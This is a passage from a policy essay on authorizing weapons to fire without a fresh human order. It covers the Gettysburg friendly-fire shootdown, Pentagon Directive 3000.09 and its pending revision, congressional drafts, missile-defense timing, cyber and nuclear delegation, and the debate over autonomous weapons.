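According to Eyer, the strike group was under attack and its ships were in effect weapons free, so a friendly pilot's safety depended heavily on IFF.

Eyer says Aegis automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before any missile shot and will not fire if the target gives the right reply. This check should be the fastest way to stop a shot, since no person has to notice anything. He believes the check failed because a fault in the ship's software sometimes delayed both IFF replies and the position reports that jets send to ships over the Link 16 data link. His account relies on unnamed informants, but a Navy official later confirmed part of it, telling reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

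Shukla counts an average of eleven failures a day in the encrypted IFF during the week before the shooting, and five failures and resets in the last five hours. The ship did not report those five to the strike group, although standing orders required working IFF. Link 16 had also been down for about three hours that evening. It was back by the time of the shooting, but investigators found its performance noticeably degraded.

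The Washington Times reports that a new watch had taken over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and that its members did not know the IFF was faulty. An aircraft that fails to reply looks far more suspicious to someone who thinks the equipment works. Some of the crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

The ship may have identified one jet correctly and then lost the identification. Eyer writes that at least one operator received a good IFF reply from it. The Gettysburg then shut down part of its radar coverage to protect its helicopter during a landing. When the radar picked up the jet again, the crew labeled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions. Eyer thinks this operator reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer.

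Greater familiarity with the carrier's routines might have made up for some of this, but the Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it three days earlier. Its crew had a few printed slides from that night's mission briefing, but according to Shukla, these left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones that fighters and missiles would share. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not speak up strongly enough.

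### The captain's decision

Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* reports that they also faulted people up and down the chain of command, partly for relying too much on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

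Captain Justin Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says his standard two-year tour had ended. Eyer, who sympathizes with Hodges, warned that the Navy tends to blame a captain and leave wider faults uncorrected. Those faults were real, but investigators thought Hodges could have understood and reduced both the equipment problems and the crew's lack of proficiency.

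None of the published accounts names the Aegis mode in use. They describe an air-warfare officer, the tactical action officer and the captain discussing the tracks, and the captain deciding to fire in self-defense. The ship was therefore probably in a mode that required a person to fire. If so, leaving automatic mode would not have helped, and neither would changing to weapons hold, which still allows fire in self-defense. The remaining options were to order the ship to hold fire or to abort a missile in flight, and both depended on someone recognizing the jets within seconds.

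### Permission that starts with silence

The radios worked on the Gettysburg. Authority to fire when contact is lost is harder to take back, because the loss of contact that brings it into force also removes the means of recalling it. An enemy who jams the link can both give the commander permission to fire and block an order to stop.

A return clause like Eisenhower's doesn't solve this problem, because until contact resumes nobody can tell the commander that the capital has survived. Moscow could still reach its generals in Cuba in October 1962, but Tehran may not have been able to reach all its units in March 2026.

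When communications are restored, the commander has to decide whether an order to stand down is genuine. An enemy has a strong motive to send a false one, so a careful commander will want to authenticate it, which takes time and requires codes that survived the attack. The superior also needs confirmation that the order was received. If no reply comes, either the order or the reply may have been lost, so the superior has to plan as if the unit might still fire.

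An expiry time ends a commander's authority to fire without any contact, but it conflicts with the purpose of that authority, which is to allow retaliation when the capital can't be reached. If a commander may retaliate only for six hours after losing touch with the capital, an enemy who learns the limit can try to keep the link down and the commander uncertain until the authority expires. A longer limit protects against that but gives a mistaken commander more time to act. A government could instead require the unit to listen on several independent channels at fixed times before firing. This gives a recall order more chances to arrive, but it delays a justified response and may expose a unit that survives by hiding.

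### Leaving a force undefended

A superior who is in contact with a unit can withdraw all of its authority to fire. This protects against errors nobody has diagnosed yet, which is especially useful after an unexplained shootdown. However, the unit can then no longer respond quickly to a real attack, as with Patriot in 2003.

The effect of withdrawing authority to fire depends on when it is withdrawn, as a hypothetical calculation for a ship shows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a cruise missile attack in the next hour. The ship stops the missile 90 percent of the time if it can fire freely and 60 percent if it must ask permission. A hit kills 37 people, as on the Stark. Withdrawing the authority for that hour then adds 0.10 × 0.30 × 37, or about 1.1 expected deaths. If the chance of wrongly shooting down a two-seat jet in that hour is 2 percent, killing both crew members, withdrawal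 prevents only 0.04 expected deaths.

The chance of another shootdown is much higher just after a mistaken shot, because the fault is probably still there and more jets may be on their way home. If that chance is 50 percent, withdrawing authority to fire prevents one expected death, nearly as many as it causes. Once the attack is over and the chance of a missile falls below about 0.4 percent an hour, withdrawal is the better choice even if the chance of a mistaken shootdown is only the original 2 percent. A commander would rarely know these numbers, but the comparison favors a short stop after a mistake, followed by a quick decision about what to restore.

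Withdrawing only part of the authority is often better. The Gettysburg's captain could have kept permission to fire at anything skimming the waves but been required to ask before firing at slower tracks at a few thousand feet. The two jets were descending through 2,000 and 5,000 feet when the shooting began, so this rule would probably have covered both. It would also have slowed the response to some drones. Commanders can instead move the friendly aircraft, for example by holding them away from the ship until someone has identified them by voice, if the aircraft have enough fuel to wait.

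Shukla reports that the strike group sharply reduced its flying after the shootdown and adopted more restrictive air-defense procedures. He argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that the known faults in IFF and the data links called for tighter control before anyone fired. The strike group could have given the cruiser freedom to fire only while IFF was working. But the crew would have had to know when it had failed, and at eleven failures a day the ship would have repeatedly lost that freedom while the Houthis were attacking.

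## What do current rules let machines do without a fresh human order?

No American law or treaty requires a person to approve each shot a weapon fires. The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy that lets machines choose and attack targets under certain conditions. The department first issued it in 2012, decades after Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot entered service. The latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

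A directive binds the department's own staff, but its leaders can change it without asking Congress. The law of war is harder to change. It requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions when they attack, but it leaves open whether a person must pick each target or a machine may do so.

### What counts as choosing a target

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only what an operator has selected. An operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as such a group. A missile sent at a column that an operator has found on a screen is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and times its own dive. A drone sent to search a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because nobody has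 selected the tanks it will find.

Homing missiles are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The directive counts a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the selected targets. In Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, a Patriot interceptor launched at a false track homed in on a real jet instead. Whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how well its crew knows what else is in the air.

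Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not mean that a human must approve every shot. An Aegis captain who approves a narrow rule for sea-skimming missiles before a deployment has exercised judgment, but an officer who approves a far looser rule arguably has too.

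The department must also have enough confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get more input from an operator. These limits matter because the number of objects a weapon could attack by mistake grows with both area and time. Suppose civilian trucks that match a drone's target criteria appear at a rate of 0.01 per square kilometer per hour. A drone searching 10 square kilometers for one hour would encounter 0.1 of them on average, and one searching 1,000 square kilometers for ten hours would encounter 100. The directive sets no maximum area or time, so both missions could comply if the commander intended them.

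It requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It also does not require the lowest possible risk of hitting the wrong target, and it notes that never firing would be the safest course.

### Who has to approve the weapon

Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review before formal development and another before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if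 it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

The review approves a type of weapon, but authority to fire it in a particular battle still comes from commanders and their rules of engagement. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

According to Lawfare, the directive neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of system and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny. Many people have nonetheless taken it for a ban. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the policy recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department thought autonomous weapons were prohibited.

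It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the department had granted waivers. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department still says little about how it applies the directive.

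### The exemption for sudden attacks

The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review. To qualify, a weapon must be supervised by an operator, target only "materiel" (equipment, not people), and provide local defense against an attack that is "time-critical" or meant to saturate the defenses. The exemption covers the defense of bases, ships, vehicles and aircraft with people on them.

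The exemption closely fits Phalanx, Aegis in Auto-Special and Patriot in automatic mode. Militaries had long accepted automatic fire from such systems, and the directive excuses them from special scrutiny. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and human judgment, and the department must document why each one qualifies.

| Proposed use | Senior review |
|---|---|
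| A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Not required |
| A supervised gun that defends a staffed base against a mass drone attack | Not required |
| A supervised weapon that protects a deployed crewless boat from other boats | Not required |
| A gun that selects and shoots at people approaching a fence | Required |
| A drone that searches for enemy tanks of a given model and attacks them | Required |
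| A defensive weapon designed to keep choosing targets after its operator loses contact | Required |
| Software that attacks an enemy's computers automatically | The directive does not apply |

The ban on selecting people under this exemption protects fewer people than it seems to, because a fighter jet counts as materiel even with people inside. The American jets that friendly forces shot down over Iraq and the Red Sea would all have counted as materiel. A system that mistakes an airliner for a bomber would also classify its target as materiel.

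The exemption does not cover offensive use, or any other use for which the department has not exempted or approved the weapon. Commanders need specific approval to modify an exempt defensive weapon to hunt targets. The United States may still build weapons that fall outside the exemption if they are approved.

If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its link, the 2012 version of the directive barred it from attacking anything an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule and covers the problem indirectly, by defining semi-autonomous weapons as ones that attack only selected targets and by listing degraded communications as a cause of failure. Under this version, a drone designed to choose its own targets once the enemy jams its link is an autonomous weapon. It cannot use the exemption because nobody can supervise it at that point, but it can go through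 the senior review.

Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls the 2023 text the first major policy update since the 2012 original, whose drafting group he led. The update widened the exemption. The 2012 version covered only the defense of crewed platforms and staffed installations, and the new one adds deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The clause on uncrewed vehicles omits the words "local defense" and "time-critical". Read literally, it exempts a supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed boat even when there is time to consult a human and no one's life is at stake. That goes well beyond the older practice, which militaries justified by the danger to a crew.

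Under the directive's definition of supervision, the operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. The operators of Phalanx and Patriot probably did not always meet that standard, since a mistaken shot could do its damage before anyone reacted. If the Pentagon applied the definition strictly, it would have to show for each system that an operator has time to notice a mistake as well as a way to stop the weapon.

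### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon must then review the policy every year to keep pace with AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One of the memorandum's aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted in a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office.

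The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have changed its internal procedures without publishing them. The 2023 version is still the best public guide to what the American military is allowed to do.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would protect American and allied troops if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' judgment. The question is reasonable because the directive's main demands are testing and human judgment, and a few changed words could weaken either. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the once obscure directive as now at the center of the Washington argument over AI and bombing.

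Part of that argument is about definitions. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticizes the Pentagon's categories because many existing weapons fit several of them, depending on the mode they are in. Its example is C-RAM, which uses a land-based Phalanx gun against rockets and mortar shells. This makes autonomous weapons harder to count, but it seems right that the category changes with the mode, since the crew's role changes too.

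CSIS raises a more serious problem in arguing that the military should treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Suppose one program picks out 200 vehicles from satellite images, another ranks them, and an officer approves the list in two minutes, or 0.6 seconds per vehicle. Ordinary missiles then destroy the vehicles. Under the directive, the missiles are semi-autonomous because an operator selected the targets, and the programs may not count as weapons at all. A definition that covered the chain would bring the software under review, but it would be harder to apply because the parts of a chain change constantly and somebody would have to decide which changes call for a new test. Just Security recommends the more modest step of updating the existing definitions without overhauling them.

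AI companies have tried to set limits through contracts. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that its suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance at home. The Pentagon's response in February and March, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented", included designating the company a supply-chain risk. A court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional, but a federal appeals court upheld this one in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A supplier's terms can therefore restrict the military only as long as the military agrees to buy on them.

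### What Congress may write into law

Congress could turn much of the directive into a statute, which a defense secretary could not rewrite. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would do so. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also make the existing review a legal requirement and spell out what human judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

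The draft includes some language from a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly. Its purpose is to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The supervision requirement could be stricter than the current directive, which allows unsupervised weapons that pass the senior review. That would depend largely on whether "allow for supervision" means throughout the mission or only while a link exists. A drone built to keep fighting when jamming cuts its link might be illegal under the first reading but acceptable under the second.

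The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. That might have helped in 2003, when the warning about Patriot's false tracks never reached Kuwait from Jordan. The repository could also show how often automatic weapons fail, but only if it recorded hours of use as well as accidents. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the weapons work against a capable enemy, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

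None of this is law yet. The House passed its version of the defense bill 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before because they opposed the war with Iran. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). Lawmakers were fighting over unrelated parts of the bill in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*) and over chip exports in early December. The two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it, so the provisions on autonomous weapons could change or disappear.

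The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a one-page memo of 30 November that discusses acquisition and "service-like" authorities, meaning powers like the Army's or Navy's to buy equipment and build up a force. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". None of the authorities in the reported passages is authority to fire, so the new command is not evidence that the Pentagon has given machines more freedom to do so.

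### Drones

Defense against small drones is the most natural extension of the exemption, because drones arrive in large numbers and shooting one down by mistake usually destroys only a machine. Falling debris and stray rounds can still kill people, especially near an American town, and a system that misidentifies a light aircraft as a drone could kill the pilot.

Hegseth has pushed the military to respond faster to drones. He issued a directive in late September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*) and an updated memo dated 5 November. Under the memo, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). "Self-imposed restrictions" must not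 delay protection.

The memo is mostly about buying and fielding equipment and does not authorize automatic fire, but it may affect how officials weigh requests. An official who refuses a request now creates a record of the risk, while the published account mentions no matching record for an official who approves one that leads to a mistaken shot. In the earlier formula for when to fire, this makes the harm from letting an attacker through more visible than the harm from shooting the wrong target. That may be a sensible correction if approvals were too slow, but any pressure it adds is toward approval.

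### Missiles in their first three minutes

In January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to develop a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome. His executive order calls for interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engine is still burning. The order does not specify whether a person must approve each shot.

There would be strong pressure to do without one. A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for roughly three minutes. If satellites need s seconds to detect and track it, and someone takes d seconds to decide, an interceptor with average speed v can reach a missile at a distance of

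r = v × (180 − s − d)

Each interceptor covers a circle whose area grows with the square of r, so the number needed to keep one always within reach is roughly proportional to 1/r². For illustration, the table uses invented figures of 60 seconds for detection and tracking and 4 km/s for average speed.

| Time to decide | Time left to fly | Reach | Interceptors needed, compared with no decision time |
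|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 s | 480 km | 1 × |
| 10 s | 110 s | 440 km | 1.2 × |
| 30 s | 90 s | 360 km | 1.8 × |
| 60 s | 60 s | 240 km | 4 × |

Giving a person 30 seconds to decide would mean buying nearly twice as many interceptors. A government could in principle afford human approval, just as a navy can buy more sensors to gain warning time, but at every budget review it would be tempted to save the money by automating the decision.

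The old defensive exemption fits such a system badly. It covers "local defense" of a base or a crewed platform, including with weapons located elsewhere, and only a generous reading would extend that to defending a whole country from orbit. If the interceptors chose their own targets, they would probably need the senior review or a waiver. A mistake would also have different consequences, because Phalanx fires at something close to the ship, while a boost-phase interceptor would strike over or near the launching country. In its first minute, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile from above.

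### Cyber operations

Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber weapons. Separate orders govern who may approve an attack on a foreign network, and presidents have delegated some of that authority to lower-ranking officials.

Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the next year, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. But the defense secretary could act without it against an imminent threat or ongoing attack if there was no time to ask. These emergency actions had to be nonlethal and limited to what was needed to reduce the threat. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions set nearly the same condition for acting without approval, but Obama's directive put much tighter limits on what the recipient could do.

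In August 2018 Trump replaced Obama's order with another secret one, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a March 2020 speech that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The secretary could then approve operations within those limits without asking the White House each time. This made advance permission routine, whereas Obama's order had reserved it for emergencies.

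Congress also passed the defense act for fiscal 2019 that month. Section 1642 lets the president and defense secretary authorize Cyber Command to disrupt an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The section is binding law, unlike the memorandum, which is an executive order that a president can revise in secret.

Both delegate to people, and as far as the public record shows, neither gives software permission to counterattack on its own. If Cyber Command wanted such software, the senior review required for a tank-hunting drone would not apply, but lawyers would still have to review the software under other rules.

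### Who must decide on nuclear use

Nuclear weapons are the one area where several governments have publicly promised to keep people in control. France, Britain and the United States made the promise in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Biden administration repeated it in its Nuclear Posture Review. More countries joined in later statements, but few of those statements are legally binding.

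| Date | Who | What they committed to | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, Britain, United States | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | Political statement |
| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
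| September 2024 | About 60 countries at a summit in Seoul, including the United States but not China | Human control and involvement in nuclear decisions | Political statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a presidential nuclear order takes positive human action | Statute, but worded as a statement of policy |

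Russia and North Korea have joined none of these. The United States included the nuclear promise in the February 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI but removed it before other countries signed on that November.

The wording also varies in scope. The 2022 texts cover actions that inform a decision, which should include judging whether a radar warning is real, while Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. A president who ordered retaliation because of a mistaken AI warning would have kept to the Biden-Xi statement but might have broken the 2022 commitments.

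The Senate draft of the defense bill would go further than any of these in one respect, because it would prohibit by law the use of AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets.

None of these commitments rules out predelegation to people. A government could authorize a commander in advance to launch if contact is lost and still keep its promise of human control. Eisenhower gave such authority to generals, and by most accounts Perimeter relied on human duty officers in its bunker. The 2022 American policy comes closest to excluding predelegation because it refers to decisions by the president, but Eisenhower's lawyers would have argued that the president made the decision when he gave the authority.

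### The decision in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. None of its protocols deals specifically with autonomy. As members gathered in Geneva in November 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the US and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on legally binding rules.

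On 21 November the members agreed to start developing international rules anyway, but did not decide whether they would be binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

The compromise let countries that want a treaty and those that oppose one accept the same decision. It creates no duty for any military today. The convention's members decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia could still block a binding protocol when the experts finish. Any protocol that passed would bind only the countries that joined it.

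## Is past predelegation a sound precedent for machine-speed war?

The talks in Geneva have produced no binding rules, so each military decides how much firing to authorize in advance. Those that want to authorize more can cite a long record of authorizing fire in advance. That record supports their case only as far as a weapon that searches for its own targets resembles a general with written instructions, a missile crew or a ship's gun.

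### Orders for events no one will see

Commanders have always given orders for events they would not see, and some weapons have long carried out such orders by themselves. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, gives several American examples. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo when it detected one, but ignored surface ships. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to an enemy ship's expected position and then searched for the ship by radar. In 2003 the Army fired shells at Iraqi forces. The shells released small munitions that each scanned a circle about 150 meters across for armored vehicles, and these munitions destroyed nearly 50 vehicles.

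In each case people chose the place and the kind of target, and the weapon later picked the individual target. Deveraux concludes that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it.

Automatic defense has also protected ships, probably including USS Gravely in 2024. When missiles hit USS Stark in 1987, the ship's gun was in standby.

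### Advance directives for weapons

Another argument for the precedent is that people decide badly when rushed. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes moving the decision to a time when nobody is shooting. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, takes as a model the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" for a system that will act too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. The process would go roughly like this:

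1. The commander works through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defense, to examine each decision. They speed up a slow one, such as an undersea surveillance craft, so that nobody stops paying attention.
2. The commander signs a directive. It covers the system's weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what.
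3. The system acts within the directive and keeps records, which the commander uses to write the next one.

Devitt argues only that a justified autonomous weapon should have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified. She holds that commanders are morally responsible for the result only if they chose freely, knew the relevant facts and were capable of making the decision. A commander whose advisers knew of a fault and did not disclose it would not meet that standard.

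Aegis crews already do something similar with their firing rules, and their record suggests that preparation of this kind helps.

Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because real illnesses don't follow the scenarios patients had in mind. She replies that a commander can limit a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not deviate from its instructions. But a doctor can notice that a directive doesn't fit the case, while a machine that cannot deviate will carry it out anyway. Patients also choose mainly for themselves, whereas a commander's directive can kill people who had no say in it.

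Deveraux is more concerned with who may use such weapons and under what limits, both of which Directive 3000.09 leaves vague. He wants the military to certify the people who plan these missions and to specify which level of command may release each weapon. Planners would work from a checklist that includes the engagement area and how long the weapon may go without human contact. A mishap database like the one for aviation safety would record failures.

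These requirements are sensible, and they matter more than his claim about the loop. He would define the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. By that definition, even a general's permission to attack anything in a province would count as control.

His examples of hunting weapons are also weaker than they look, because the United States has mostly decided not to use weapons that search wide areas. It never fired the Tomahawk anti-ship missile at an enemy. The Air Force tested a small munition that could search a wide area for vehicles, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary whom Deveraux quotes, says leaders feared it would hit the wrong things, especially as the search area or the mission grew. Scharre puts more weight on cost, since few commanders would risk an expensive missile on a target they had not located.

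### What militaries have come to accept

Bode and Watts see the history of air-defense systems, which at least 89 militaries use, as a warning. They argue that decades of practice have made it seem normal for operators to have only a small role in the decision to fire. No government announced this as a policy. Diplomats may therefore spend years writing a standard of "meaningful human control" when armed forces have already settled on a lower one.

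They set three conditions for meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, must understand the situation, and must be able to question the machine's choice. They consider control at the moment of use decisive, while Deveraux gives the most weight to decisions people make before switching the weapon on.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Deveraux accepts that oversight of defensive systems may be less meaningful than claimed, and that militaries kept using them after accidents that killed friendly forces and civilians. He treats the militaries' tolerance of these problems as a precedent, but it doesn't show that the arrangement works.

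Past accidents give some support to each view. Having a human decide whether to fire did little to protect the Tornado, and better preparation would have helped more. But Lieutenant White's wingman survived because officers doubted their screen at the time, without any plan that identified this particular track as false.

Faster fighting would leave less time for such doubts. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre expects drone swarms to push defenders toward more autonomy and attackers to do the same, until people cannot supervise everything their systems do and have to trust them. He nonetheless wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and he blames the delays on slow purchasing and resistance to change, not ethical rules.

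### Rules that no one can read

An Aegis captain can read a firing rule and check whether an airliner would meet its criteria. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that nobody can do this with a system that has learned from examples. Such a system may also fail without warning when conditions differ from those in its training. Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone and satellite images, had learned from footage of the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added images from there.

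An enemy can exploit the same weakness. By putting tape on a stop sign, researchers have made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. An army could try to disguise its launchers in a similar way, or make a bus look like a launcher.

The contrast with older weapons is real, but ARI overstates it. Patriot ran on written rules, yet investigators still disagree about what its radars detected in 2003, and even Aegis operators have had trouble following how their own rules interact.

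Defenders can also place a learned system within written limits. A drone might use a neural network to recognize tanks while plain rules limit where it may fly, for how long, and how many times it may strike. People can inspect those rules even if they can't inspect the network. Deveraux expects that full explanations may be unattainable and that policy may have to rely on audits after the fact.

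Written limits reduce the damage from a mistake, but many weapons can still make the same mistake at once. If 1,000 drones run the same software and it misidentifies a certain kind of bus as a missile launcher, any drone that finds such a bus may attack it. Human crews are less uniform. On the night White died, one Patriot unit fired at a false missile and another waited.

### When both sides automate

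In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (2018), the law professor Ashley Deeks retells a scenario in which Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their border, each side with an armed robot. An Estonian trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot detects the shots and reacts at once, though nobody on either side wanted a fight.

In a simple model, escalation comes from the rule each side follows when it replies, and speed removes the chance to notice that the rule is bad. Suppose each side answers an attack with one 20 percent larger, perhaps because its sensors overcount what hit it. After 30 replies, the attacks are 1.2³⁰, or about 237, times as large as the first. At one reply per second, this takes half a minute. If leaders take ten minutes over each reply, it takes five hours, and somebody would probably stop it. If each reply were 20 percent smaller than the last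 attack, the exchange would die out at any speed.

Most automatic ship defense does not contribute to such a spiral, because an interceptor destroys the incoming missile and not the launcher. If two fleets faced each other with their guns in automatic mode, the guns would not fire until someone launched a missile or flew an aircraft too close. A system that strikes back at the attacker's ships or bases is not limited to stopping incoming weapons, so it could feed the spiral.

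No war is known to have begun this way. But the Cuban missile crisis shows the value of slowness, because Kennedy had time to decide against retaliating after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2.

*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025) collects policy briefs from an Australian research project on these dangers. In one of them, Deeks recommends that close allies test their AI systems against each other to learn how they interact. That is good advice, but it does not help with an adversary's system, which will not be available for testing. In another brief, Benjamin Zala warns that AI can also cause a war by giving human leaders a false alarm. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful and suggest that AI might help leaders recognize when an opponent is acting out of fear.

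### Can a president delegate war to a machine?

Deeks also raises a constitutional concern in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. She compares autonomous systems that start using force in self-defense with Eisenhower's delegation to military commanders and with later delegations for cyber operations. Delegation can weaken civilian command, produce actions the president did not intend, and hide who made the decision. All of these problems might get worse if the delegate is a machine. One of her examples is a cyber system that responds to an attack by setting off implants it had already placed in the attacker's networks, causing physical damage.

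A defender could reply that a machine is not a delegate, because the president or a commander sets the rule and the computer carries it out, much as a fuse does. This is persuasive for a rule like "shoot down missiles that are about to hit the ship", but much less so for "respond to an imminent attack", because something has to judge what counts as imminent. Eisenhower's generals would have had to make that sort of judgment about a "major" attack, and software that makes it fills the same role.

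The stakes also differ. Presidents have long claimed the power to repel sudden attacks without asking Congress, and shooting down a missile fits easily within that claim. Damaging another country's power grid may start a war, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

Deeks wants Congress to legislate strong oversight, and asks whether it could at least require presidents to report such delegations. Eisenhower's example suggests that they would not do so voluntarily. Feaver and Geers note that the government is supposed to publish presidential delegations in the *Federal Register*, its official journal, but never did so for nuclear authority. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses Deeks's later book of that name, which describes how government secrecy and opaque AI combine. Eisenhower's instructions were secret, but the few people allowed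 to read them could see what they permitted.

### How well the nuclear analogy fits cyber war

Feaver and Geers offer a useful way to judge a precedent. They list the features of nuclear war that led presidents to predelegate, then ask which of those features cyber conflict shares.

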